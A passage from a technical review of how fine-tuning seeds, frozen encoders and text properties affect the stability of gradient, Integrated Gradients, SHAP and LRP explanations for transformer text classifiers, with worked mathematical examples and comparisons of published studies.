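| DistilRoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The paper's text describes the 0.68 for gradient saliency as another comparison with the random head, but its tables show that it compares the two trained classifiers. The two kinds of overlap were within 0.10 of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations for gradient saliency, 12 for SmoothGrad, 7 for IG and none for KernelSHAP. Using the top 10% of tokens instead of the top 25% gave nearly the same counts.

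An overlap of 0.68 between two trained classifiers is no evidence that their heads learned to rely on the same words, because a classifier whose head has learned nothing produces just as much overlap. A user who sees "suspense" highlighted for two separately trained classifiers might take this as confirmation, but their shared encoder could have put the word at the top whatever the heads had learned.

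A look at the gradient shows how this can happen. The classifiers average the encoder's output vectors into one vector $h$, and the head computes the class score from $h$. By the chain rule, the gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = J_i^{\top} v, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad v = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

The matrix $J_i$ describes how strongly, and in which directions, changes to the token's embedding move $h$, and it depends only on the encoder and the text. The head enters only through $v$, which is the same for every token. Suppose the same change to either of two tokens moves $h$ in the same direction, but three times as far for the first token, so that $J_1 = 3J_2$. Then the first token's gradient is three times as long as the second's for every head. A different head can change the ranking only if the tokens move $h$ in different directions.

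Taking the L2 norm also discards the sign of each token's effect. Replacing $v$ by $-v$ reverses the effect of every token on the score but leaves the length of every gradient the same. KernelSHAP scores have a sign, and Zafar and colleagues mention no step that removes it. A random head that reverses a word's effect can therefore move that word from the top of the KernelSHAP ranking to the bottom, while its gradient saliency hardly changes. Part of KernelSHAP's advantage in this test may come from the sign, and gradient times input with its sign kept might have done better than the L2 norm.

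Calling the classifier with the random head "untrained", as the paper does, is also too strong. On film-review sentences, which fall into two classes of nearly equal size, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, but the four classifiers with random heads had accuracies of 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. Swapping the labels would turn 21% into 79%, so the encoders already separated positive from negative sentences well, and the random heads only determined which group got which label. Some of the overlap with the trained classifier may therefore come from sentiment information that both use. Randomising the encoder as well would be a cleaner test, and Zafar and colleagues suggest work on the pretrained embeddings as a next step.

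Some of the individual comparisons are weak for other reasons:

- RoBERTa with a random head appears to give every full film review the same label. Its accuracy is 51%, and replacing nearly all the tokens almost never changes the label. (The paper's text assigns this case to DistilBERT, but its table shows that it is RoBERTa.) Without this combination, the overlap is 0.69 between seeds and 0.69 with the random head for gradient saliency, 0.58 and 0.48 for IG, and 0.66 and 0.25 for KernelSHAP.
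- On the biographies, the classifiers with random heads were right 1% to 3% of the time. The trained ones were right 86% of the time, so the two can have given the same label to at most about 17% of the texts, and probably to far fewer. If Zafar and colleagues used only texts with matching labels here too, these averages come from a small sample.

The main result holds without the faulty RoBERTa case. Training the head barely changes the gradient saliency attributions, changes the IG attributions somewhat, and clearly changes the KernelSHAP attributions.

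Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the classifiers with random heads. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest attribution, until the label changed. For BERT on film-review sentences, they had to replace 42% of the tokens when ranked by gradient saliency, 43% by IG, 26% by KernelSHAP and 49% in random order. They consider it a failure that the methods beat random order on a classifier that has not learned the task. That seems too harsh, because a classifier with a random head still responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The result is better read as a warning about deletion tests, since a method can score well even when the words it highlights have nothing to do with what the classifier learned in training.

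A follow-up, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), repeated both tests on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, and compared token scores with sentence scores. With IG, sentence scores agreed more between seeds than token scores did in most cases. But sentence scores also agreed more with those of the classifier with the random head, which is a worse result on that test. Higher agreement between seeds is therefore not always an improvement.

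### Different pretraining runs

In all the BERT experiments so far, the classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used ten encoders from MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models each pretrained from different random starting weights. They fine-tuned each encoder on film-review sentences and compared the explanations for all 45 pairs of models using Jaccard@25% and Spearman correlation.

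Ferrando and colleagues wanted to test ALTI, a new attribution method, against gradient saliency, gradient times input and IG. In each layer, ALTI estimates how much each token's vector contributes to each output vector by measuring the distance between the contribution and the output. It then multiplies these estimates through the layers to get each token's share in the final vector that represents the whole text. On both measures, ALTI's explanations were more alike across the ten models than those of the gradient methods. The researchers plot the distributions of the results but give no table of averages.

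The comparison is less favourable to ALTI than it looks, because ALTI ignores the classification head. Its scores therefore cannot reflect differences in the head between seeds, and a token gets the same score whichever class is being explained. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. ALTI's scores still carry information about the prediction. With BERT on film-review sentences, deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.32 on average for ALTI and by 0.22 for IG.

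Ferrando and colleagues did not compare different fine-tuning seeds on a single encoder, so it is unclear how much of the variation in this experiment comes from pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), the paper that introduced the encoders, has relevant evidence about behaviour, though not about attributions. It reports gender bias scores for models that decide which person a pronoun refers to, with five training runs for each pretrained encoder. The average score per encoder was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11. Random groups of five runs, drawn without regard to the encoder, had a spread of only 0.05. Most of the variation in the bias scores therefore came from the pretraining run.

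If attributions behave similarly, experiments with a single pretrained encoder understate how much explanations could differ between independently built classifiers. Those experiments are still the more relevant ones for a developer who only repeats the fine-tuning of the same encoder.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few studies published after 2022 appear to test how the random seed affects gradient saliency or IG attributions for text classifiers. Newer work mostly uses other methods or other data.

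Loncour and colleagues ran the largest recent experiments on text, with 200 fine-tuned models per dataset, but they explained the models with LRP. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) looks for words that make exam questions easier or harder for one group of test-takers than for another. The researchers suspected that the seed could strongly affect the explanations, so they fine-tuned both models again with a new seed. They used only SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP.

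*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varies the model's seed and the explanation method's seed separately to measure how much disagreement each causes. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, which are tables of numbers rather than texts, while the sampling inside SHAP caused more on the larger ones. This supports the suspicion that sampling partly explains KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.65 in the experiments of Zafar and colleagues.

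*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), is the closest recent counterpart for gradients and IG, but it covers tables and images. They trained 100 networks for each condition, varying the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout, either separately or together. Like Zafar and colleagues, they compared the top-ranked features only where two models predicted the same class. Networks with similar accuracy could highlight different features. On tables, varying the starting weights generally led to the lowest agreement, while on images the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less.

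Apicella and colleagues gave every layer new starting weights, whereas a fine-tuned BERT classifier has random starting weights only in its head. The order of the examples and dropout could therefore matter relatively more for BERT, so Zafar and colleagues may have missed more variation by changing only the starting weights than Apicella and colleagues' result suggests.

### The studies side by side

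| Study | Models and seeds | Measure | Result for gradient methods | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhyastha and Jain | CNNs, 10 seeds | Relative entropy; Jaccard distance, top 20% | Unstable, with the same trend as attention | Gradients on two datasets only; accuracies differ |
| Wu and Ong | BERT, 2 seeds | Pearson correlation | 0.81 to 0.91 for saliency; IG not tested | No check of equivalence or labels |
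| Zafar and colleagues | Four encoders, 2 seeds | Jaccard@25% | Saliency 0.47 to 0.81; IG 0.35 to 0.82 | New starting weights in the head only |
| Ferrando and colleagues | BERT, 10 pretraining seeds | Jaccard@25%; Spearman correlation | Less stable than ALTI | One dataset; ALTI ignores the head |

Wu and Ong describe the effect of the seed as limited, while Zafar and colleagues refer to a lack of robustness in their title. Their numbers are closer than these descriptions, and much of the apparent conflict could come from the choice of measure. If the scores of two classifiers followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the classifiers would share about 77% of their top quarter of tokens, giving a Jaccard@25% of about 0.63. A correlation of 0.8 would give about 0.51. On this conversion, Wu and Ong's correlations for gradient saliency correspond to a Jaccard@25% of roughly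 0.52 to 0.65, and Zafar and colleagues measured 0.63 to 0.76 for gradient saliency with BERT. The conversion is rough because real token scores are more skewed than a normal distribution.

The two studies that give numerical results for gradient methods compare only one pair of models per setting, and the two that use ten seeds show their gradient results only as plots. Together they show that the overlap is well above chance and well below 1, but not how often a new seed produces an unusually different explanation. A developer who retrains a classifier with an average IG overlap of 0.56 can expect roughly three in ten of the highlighted tokens to change. At 0.35, the lowest value for RoBERTa, nearly half would change.

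## Which texts and training choices make explanations vary more?

The experiments with the most seeds used LRP instead of gradient saliency or IG, so their figures do not transfer directly to the gradient methods. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports that three chest X-ray classifiers, all of which performed almost perfectly, changed places in the stability ranking when the researchers switched attribution methods. Because LRP lacks implementation invariance, some of the variation in the LRP experiments may also come from internal differences between classifiers that never affect their outputs.

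LRP is still related to the gradient methods. Bogaert and colleagues explain that the version in these experiments uses gradients to divide each unit's score among the units of the previous layer. But an LRP result is a good reason to expect the same pattern with gradients only if a mathematical argument also supports it; otherwise, the pattern is a hypothesis to test.

### Two hundred versions of one news classifier

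Bogaert and colleagues' experiment with 200 CamemBERT news classifiers, first published in French in 2023, includes all the randomness of ordinary fine-tuning because each seed controlled every random choice and training changed the whole encoder. Zafar and colleagues varied only the head's starting weights.

The researchers chose two short news texts, one with 49 tokens and one with 51. For each text, the table gives the Pearson correlation between the joined explanations of half the models and those of the other half, with the confidence interval in brackets:

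| Models | 49-token text | 51-token text |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.45) |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.55) |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.45) |

Only the groups of 100 or fewer models pass the researchers' test for equivalence, but the choice of group hardly affects the disagreement, so differences in accuracy explain little of it. The text matters much more. Both texts are news and almost equally long, yet their intervals do not overlap in the first three rows.

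These correlations are low. The calculation compares different models' scores for the same word, so the result is roughly the correlation between two individual models. If all pairs of models agree equally, 0.15 and 0.42 correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.65 with the mean explanation. Wu and Ong reported 0.79 to 0.89 for LRP with two BERT models. They used sentiment data and may have pooled tokens from different texts, but the gap is too large to treat either set of numbers as typical of LRP.

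Two texts are also a small and not very representative sample. News articles in this dataset average 360 tokens, so the models trained mostly on much longer texts than these two.

In one example from the paper, three models correctly classified a news text about a parliamentary motion, but their explanations differed. The explanations for two models gave high scores to commas, quotation marks and the conjunctions "que" ("that") and "et" ("and"). The explanation for the third mostly highlighted political actors: "partis" ("parties"), "gouvernement" ("government") and "l'Union européenne" ("the European Union"). A reader would conclude from the first two explanations that the classifier recognises the style of news writing, and from the third that it recognises the subject.

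The researchers also trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features such as the proportion of adjectives, negation words and question marks. Its training always converges to the same solution, so a text gets the same explanation every time. But its accuracy was only 88.9%, and it made 65 to 77 more errors on the 1,000 test articles than the 100 most accurate CamemBERT models did.

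An explanation that does not vary can still be incomplete. The logistic regression's explanations highlight words by dividing each feature's weight among the words that belong to it. But two features, average word length and vocabulary variety, describe the whole article, so highlighting individual words cannot properly show their influence. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the explanations less faithful.

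### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

How much of the network a developer trains has a large effect on how much explanations vary. In their later paper on stability metrics, Bogaert and colleagues trained CamemBERT on the same news and opinion articles in two ways. They either trained all the weights or froze the encoder, keeping its pretrained weights fixed and training only the head. For a text of 51 words, they kept the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation.

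With a frozen encoder, the explanations from 100 seeds contained only ten different words in total, compared with the seven there would have been if all 100 had agreed. With a fine-tuned encoder, the explanations together contained most of the words in the text.

Counting the different words across all 100 lists makes the fine-tuned models look somewhat less stable than they are, because a single unusual model can add up to seven new words. Random seven-word lists from 100 models would almost certainly cover all 51 words, so covering most of them does not mean the choices were random. The small number for the frozen encoder also depends on the cut-off. When the researchers kept the scores of all 51 words, most had non-zero scores with the frozen encoder too.

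The formula $g_i = J_i^{\top} v$ suggests a similar effect for gradient saliency. With a frozen encoder, every seed has the same $J_i$, so the attributions can differ only through $v$, which comes from the head. Fine-tuning lets both $J_i$ and $v$ change. IG averages gradients of this form along its path, so with a frozen encoder it also varies only through the head.

However, the higher agreement does not show that the frozen models' explanations are better. Zafar and colleagues' random-head test showed that, for gradient saliency, a shared encoder can produce similar highlights whatever the head has learned. Bogaert and colleagues did not run such a test or report the frozen models' accuracy, so a developer cannot tell from this experiment how much accuracy they would lose in exchange for the added stability.

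### Length, word order and missing keywords

Real articles differ in too many ways to show which property of a text makes its explanations unstable. In *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) therefore built artificial datasets in which one word determines the class. This is a master's thesis from UCLouvain, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study. Some of its experiments also appear in the 2026 paper by Loncour and colleagues.

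Loncour took Wikipedia sentences that contain a first name and replaced the name with "John" for one class and "James" for the other. Both classes used the same sentences, so only the name could reveal the label. For each dataset, he fine-tuned 100 RoBERTa models with different seeds. All of them had an accuracy of at least 99% and made the same predictions on the 100 new texts to be explained. He then correlated each model's LRP explanation with the mean explanation of the other 99.

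For texts of ten words, this correlation was close to 1 for every text, and every model gave the name the highest score. Loncour concludes that explanations of news articles are probably unstable because the task is difficult, not because LRP is faulty. The experiment is not enough to support this conclusion, because it shows that LRP can consistently find a single decisive word but not how LRP behaves when the evidence is spread over many words.

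Longer texts had less stable explanations. Loncour randomly matched 100 texts of ten words with 100 texts of 50 words, and the confidence intervals overlapped in only 12 pairs. The absolute difference is small, however, because the correlations for both lengths were close to 1. In the 50-word text he examined more closely, the name remained the top word for all models, and the variation came from the small scores of the other words.

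A simple calculation shows how length alone can lower the correlation. Suppose the decisive word always scores 1, and every other word has a mean score of 0 that varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$. For a text of $n$ words, the correlation between one explanation and the mean explanation is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\tfrac1n}{1-\tfrac1n+(n-1)\sigma^2}}.$$

This gives a Pearson correlation of 0.99 for ten words and 0.94 for 50, although no individual word has become less stable. A user who looks only at the top word would notice no difference. This may be why Wu and Ong, who also used Pearson correlations, found lower agreement for longer texts, while Zafar and colleagues, who compared only the top 25% of tokens, found no consistent effect.

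Word order had a similarly small effect. Loncour shuffled the words of each text in the same way for both classes, so the label could still be predicted from the name. With ten words, explanations of the shuffled texts were less stable in almost every case, but with 50 words there was no clear difference. He suggests that because the models were pretrained on normal sentences, they form spurious connections between words that don't belong together. Loncour and colleagues likewise suspect that LRP picks up weak links between words where there should be none, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

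The effect was much larger when one class had no keyword at all. Loncour first replaced the name with a random word, as in "be is going to the beach tomorrow", but the explanations often highlighted the misplaced word, which suggests that it still identified the class. Loncour then deleted the name from the 50-word texts. The correlation with the mean explanation fell to 0.6 on average and to 0.45 for the least stable text, although the models still classified almost every text correctly. An average correlation of 0.6 with the mean corresponds to about 0.36 between two individual models.

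LRP must distribute its scores over the words that are present, but the label for this class depends on a word being absent. Such classes are common in practice, such as neutral reviews, which lack strongly positive or negative words.

IG could have the same problem. If the output is the probability of the "no name" class and the baseline is a row of unknown-word tokens, a classifier may give the baseline nearly the same probability as the text, since neither contains "John". By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between these two probabilities, which would be almost zero. Individual tokens could still have positive and negative scores that cancel out, but small differences between seeds could easily reorder them. Loncour did not test IG, so this is a prediction.

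The alternative class can also affect stability. When Loncour used "Jane" instead of "James", the explanations became less stable for both classes, and the "John" texts were affected most, even though their wording had not changed. He has no explanation for this. The experiment used only one female name, so it cannot show whether gender is the cause.

### Does a harder task lead to less stable explanations?

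Loncour found no link between a task's difficulty and the stability of its explanations. He compared the news and opinion articles, shortened to at most 100 tokens, with positive and negative reviews from the French film website AlloCiné. For each task he fine-tuned CamemBERT with 200 seeds and kept 100 equivalent models. The film reviews were harder to classify, with a mean accuracy of 87.5% against 90.9% for the articles (these figures are from the table in his results chapter, while the chapter's text gives about 85% and 95%). But stability was similar, and many of the confidence intervals overlapped when he randomly paired 60 texts from each task. For the film reviews, the correlation with the mean explanation was around 0.5.

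Two tasks with such similar accuracies are weak evidence that difficulty has no effect. On the artificial datasets, models with nearly perfect accuracy had correlations close to 1 for texts with a name but about 0.6 for texts without one, so high accuracy does not guarantee stable explanations.

Within the news task, explanations were more stable for news texts than for opinion pieces. Loncour had expected the opposite because opinion pieces contain more expressive words. He suggests that news articles follow a more standard form, while opinion pieces may contain several telling words, any of which could explain the label. For the film reviews, he found no clear difference in stability between positive and negative texts.

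The words that Bogaert and colleagues extracted from their CamemBERT explanations fit this suggestion. The top words for news include many weekdays and reporting verbs, such as "jeudi" ("Thursday") and "précise" ("specifies"), which recur across articles. The opinion list is more varied, with words such as "imaginez" ("imagine"), "désastre" ("disaster") and "idéologie" ("ideology").

The later paper by Loncour and colleagues casts doubt on the claim that difficulty is irrelevant. They compared the news and opinion articles with astrophysics and number theory abstracts. Their models classified the abstracts with 99.8% accuracy, against about 96% for the articles. This time, stability differed significantly between the tasks, and by more than it had for word order or the presence of a keyword. The researchers attribute the difference to the more distinctive vocabulary of the two scientific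 fields, which also makes the abstracts easier to classify.

The comparison cannot separate vocabulary from other possible causes. The abstracts are in English and average 148 tokens, while the articles are in French and average 339. The researchers also used different encoders, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. A cleaner test would keep the language, length and encoder the same and change only how clearly the words distinguish the classes.

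## Why can classifiers that give the same labels have different attributions?

Two classifiers can give the same label to every possible text and still have opposite attributions. A model with only two inputs is enough to show this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two words of praise, such as "deft" and "gripping", with the value 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if it is not. The score is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+(2-a)\,x_2,$$

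and the label is positive if the score is above 0.05. With $a=1.9$, nearly all the weight is on "deft", and with $a=0.1$, nearly all of it is on "gripping":

| Words in the text | Score, $a=1.9$ | Score, $a=0.1$ | Label from both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Negative |
| "deft" only | 1.9 | 0.1 | Positive |
| "gripping" only | 0.1 | 1.9 | Positive |
| Both | 2 | 2 | Positive |

For the text with both words, IG with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(1.9, 0.1)$ for the first model and $(0.1, 1.9)$ for the second. The gradients are the same pairs. One user would see "deft" highlighted and another would see "gripping", and both explanations would be faithful, because each model gets 95% of its score from the highlighted word.

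These different attributions violate neither of IG's main axioms. Completeness holds because both pairs of attributions sum to 2. Implementation invariance does not apply because the two models give different scores to a text with only one of the words. Every value of $a$ between 0.05 and 1.95 gives the same four labels, so IG can assign "deft" anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5% of the score.

### Equal labels are not equal functions

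In a two-class model, the label depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. Gradients and IG depend on the slope of the score, and scores with many different slopes can give the same labels.

Sundararajan and colleagues had random starting weights in mind when they proposed implementation invariance. A network with more weights than it needs can represent one function in several ways, and the starting weights may determine which of them training reaches. The simplest example is swapping two units in a hidden layer along with their connections. This reorders the weights but leaves the function unchanged, so gradient saliency and IG also stay the same. Implementation invariance doesn't guarantee the same attributions when a new seed leads to a different function.

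Zafar and colleagues present their comparison of two seeds as a practical version of implementation invariance, and expected the attributions to match if the predictions did. This expectation is too strong, because the two-word model shows that classifiers can agree on every label and still have different attributions.

Two classifiers can have different attributions even if they give every text the same score. Compare the scores $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1^2x_2$. Both are 1 if the text contains both words and 0 otherwise. But at $(1,1)$ the gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and IG gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. The functions differ only at values between 0 and 1, which no text has, but their derivatives depend on those values. This can also happen in a real classifier, because its vocabulary has a finite set of embeddings, and gradients and IG also depend on how the classifier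 behaves between them. The Shapley value uses only the scores of the four possible texts, so it assigns $\tfrac12$ to each word in both models.

Completeness does not determine the attributions either, since for a text of 20 tokens it provides only one equation for 20 unknowns. Even for a single model, many attributions can satisfy it, because Sundararajan and colleagues show that averaging gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the text is enough. For the score $x_1x_2$, the straight path gives each word $\tfrac12$, while a path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ gives the first word 0 and the second word 1.

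### Same probabilities, different logit gradients

A classifier with one logit per class has a further source of ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{z_k}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

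However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose the logits for "positive" and "negative" are $2x_1$ and $0$, so the second word has no effect on the prediction. Adding $3x_2$ to both logits gives $2x_1+3x_2$ and $3x_2$. All probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the positive logit is now $(2,3)$, which makes the irrelevant second word look more important than the first. IG on that logit gives the same attributions for the text with both words.

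Ordinary training can leave such a shared term in the logits. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class, also sum to zero. The average of these vectors therefore stays at its random initial value, and it adds the same term to every logit, which doesn't affect predictions. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, makes this term smaller. Its size in a fine-tuned BERT has to be measured.

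This problem is easy to avoid by attributing the probability or the difference between two logits. Neither changes when $g$ is added, so their attributions don't change either. The problem doesn't arise in a two-class model with a single logit, because there is no second logit to share the term.

Some ambiguity remains even when the attribution explains the probability or the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the gradient by up to $m\epsilon$ in every dimension, which grows without limit as $m$ increases.

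IG averages such waves away if they rise and fall along its path, but not if they run across it. Take the two-word model with $a=1$, whose attributions are $(1,1)$, and add $0.001\sin\big(1000(x_1-x_2)\big)$ to the score. No score changes by more than 0.001. Along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the two inputs are always equal, so the added term is zero. But the term's partial derivatives there are 1 and $-1$, so IG now gives $(2,0)$. The total is still 2, but all of it is now attributed to the first word.

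### Same labels, arbitrary gradients

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves a more general result for gradients. For any two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is a second classifier that gives the same label as the first at every point of the input space and has the same gradient as $g$ except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. The function $g$ can be unrelated to the task.

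The proof constructs this classifier in three steps:

1. Divide the input space into regions in which the original classifier gives a single label.
2. In each positive region, add a constant to $g$ that is large enough to make it positive everywhere. In each negative region, subtract a constant that makes it negative everywhere. The labels are now correct, and constants do not affect gradients.
3. Inside the thin strip, multiply the result by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so that the pieces join without a jump.

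The theorem is stronger than the two-word example in one respect, because the labels match on all real-valued inputs, not only on actual texts. It also undermines IG slightly less than gradient saliency. If the path from the baseline crosses the boundary, IG divides the sudden rise there according to the boundary's orientation, which the labels determine. The labels constrain the gradients along the rest of the path no more than they constrain any single gradient.

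A weakness of IG is that it can give different attributions to two models that are identical around a text but differ elsewhere on the path. For example, $\min(1, 2x_1)$ and $\min(1, 2x_2)$ both equal 1 in a neighbourhood of $(1,1)$, so gradient saliency is $(0,0)$ for both, but IG gives $(1,0)$ for the first and $(0,1)$ for the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. (Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.) For any two different attributions of a feature, there are two models that have these attributions but respond identically to small changes in the feature. The theorem requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ReLU networks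 of reasonable size.

In the example with $\min$, the difference in IG is still informative, because deleting the first word would change only the first model's score. But the example also shows that IG can vary between seeds for reasons unrelated to how the classifiers behave near the text. This may be why IG was less stable than gradient saliency in most of Zafar and colleagues' comparisons, although they did not test this explanation.

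### Does training produce such pairs of classifiers?

The theorems prove that two classifiers can give the same labels and have different gradients, but not that training ever produces such classifiers. Even if a network's gradients can be unrelated to its task, this might never happen in a trained network.

Black and colleagues looked for the effect in networks trained on tables and images. For each table dataset, they trained 500 networks with different starting weights and compared the gradient saliency of 24 of them pair by pair. As a baseline, they compared the same network's explanations of different data points. On census data, two networks shared 83% of their top five features for the same person, compared with 46% for one network's explanations of two different people. On German credit applications, the figures were 27% and 20%. On brain recordings for detecting seizures, they were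 12% and 14%, so two networks' explanations of the same recording overlapped no more than one network's explanations of different recordings.

For 57% of the test cases in the credit data, the 24 networks did not all give the same label, which probably explains some of the disagreement between their attributions. On the seizure data the proportion was only 6%, so different labels cannot explain the low overlap there. None of these datasets contains text, and none of the table networks started from a pretrained encoder.

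The best evidence that seeds lead to different functions in text classifiers comes from their predictions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences was almost identical across runs, between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

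*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these 100 models. The more successful ones used sentence structure, while the others relied on something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. The paper cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of weight space where the loss is low. A classifier that uses word order and one that ignores it should have different attributions on at least some sentences, and identical attributions would hide a real difference. However, McCoy and colleagues compared predictions, not attributions, and a difference that appears on swapped sentences may have little effect on ordinary ones.

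Seeds also affect ordinary sentences to some extent. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Zhong and colleagues that two fine-tuning seeds lead to different predictions on about 8% of MNLI examples. Ren, Guo and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of 25 BERT encoders that differed only in the pretraining seed. Before measuring the distance between two encoders, they learned an invertible mapping from one's vectors to the other's, so that a change of coordinates would not count as a difference. The remaining distance was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the later ones. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.12 in the later layers, while the early layers stayed similar.

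This is consistent with the CamemBERT experiment in which explanations varied much more with a fine-tuned encoder than with a frozen one. But Ren and colleagues did not measure attributions, and the distance between internal vectors does not determine how much attributions disagree.

Experiments have separately established that text classifiers' attributions vary between seeds and that the functions the classifiers compute do too. The differences in function plausibly cause the differences in attribution, but the experiments do not show which properties of texts or networks are responsible. There are three main candidates.

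### Redundant evidence

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in texts may be one reason for the different attributions, for example when several words in a review praise the film. If any one of these words is enough to predict the label, the training data may not determine how a classifier divides the weight among them.

A linear model shows how the random seed can then determine the attributions. Suppose "deft" and "gripping" have the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and always occur together in the training texts. The loss depends only on $w_1+w_2$, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays the same. If training stops when the sum is 2, a seed with the starting weights $(0.3, -0.1)$ ends at $(1.2, 0.8)$, and one with $(-0.5, 0.4)$ ends at $(0.55, 1.45)$. The two models give every training text the same score, but "deft" ranks above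 "gripping" in the first and below it in the second.

Texts that contain only one of the words would reduce this freedom. With the score minus the threshold as the logit, the average cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of positive texts with "deft" alone and with "gripping" alone is 0.41 for both $a=1.9$ and $a=0.1$ but 0.33 for $a=1$, so training would favour an even split. Weight decay also favours an even split, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. In addition, BERT's word embeddings are already trained before fine-tuning, so the seed has less direct influence on individual words than in this model.

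When evidence is redundant, two models may be more alike than they appear from their attributions. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes explaining a decision through sufficient input subsets, the smallest sets of features that lead to the same decision when all other features are missing, and demonstrates the method on text models, among others. In the two-word example, "deft" and "gripping" are each sufficient alone in both models, so the sufficient subsets are identical although the attributions are reversed. Which description is better depends on whether the user wants to know about the label or the size of the score.

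Loncour's results on artificial datasets fit the redundancy explanation, since LRP explanations were almost perfectly stable when a single name determined the class. They do not confirm it, because he did not test sentences with several interchangeable keywords. A direct test would add a second and third such keyword to the same sentences and check whether gradient saliency and IG become less stable.

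### Noisy gradients in deep networks

The attributions may also differ because the gradient changes erratically from one point to the next. Its value at a given text then depends on fine details of the network that hardly affect the prediction. The wave $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ is an artificial example.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found this behaviour in untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

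They prove that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ in a plain network, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit in question and the output. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. Typically, only half of the units in a layer that are active for one input are also active for the other, so each layer halves the proportion of paths that the two inputs share. With 12 layers, the correlation is $1/4096$.

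This figure does not apply to BERT, which has 12 layers in its standard version, because BERT has skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues find that the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ in networks with skip connections and suitable normalisation. Their analysis also covers only networks with random weights, and they expect shattering to decrease during training.

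Some evidence suggests that noisy gradients are not the main cause. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which should cancel erratic variation, but Zafar and colleagues found it no more stable between seeds than ordinary gradient saliency. This result is not conclusive, because it may depend on how much noise SmoothGrad adds, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from larger-scale differences between the classifiers' functions, which averaging over a small neighbourhood cannot remove.

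### Confidence on shortened texts

Zafar and colleagues also cite a finding from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). Feng, Wallace and colleagues removed words from a text one at a time, always choosing the word with the lowest gradient times input, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. When they searched over several removal orders, often only one or two words were left.

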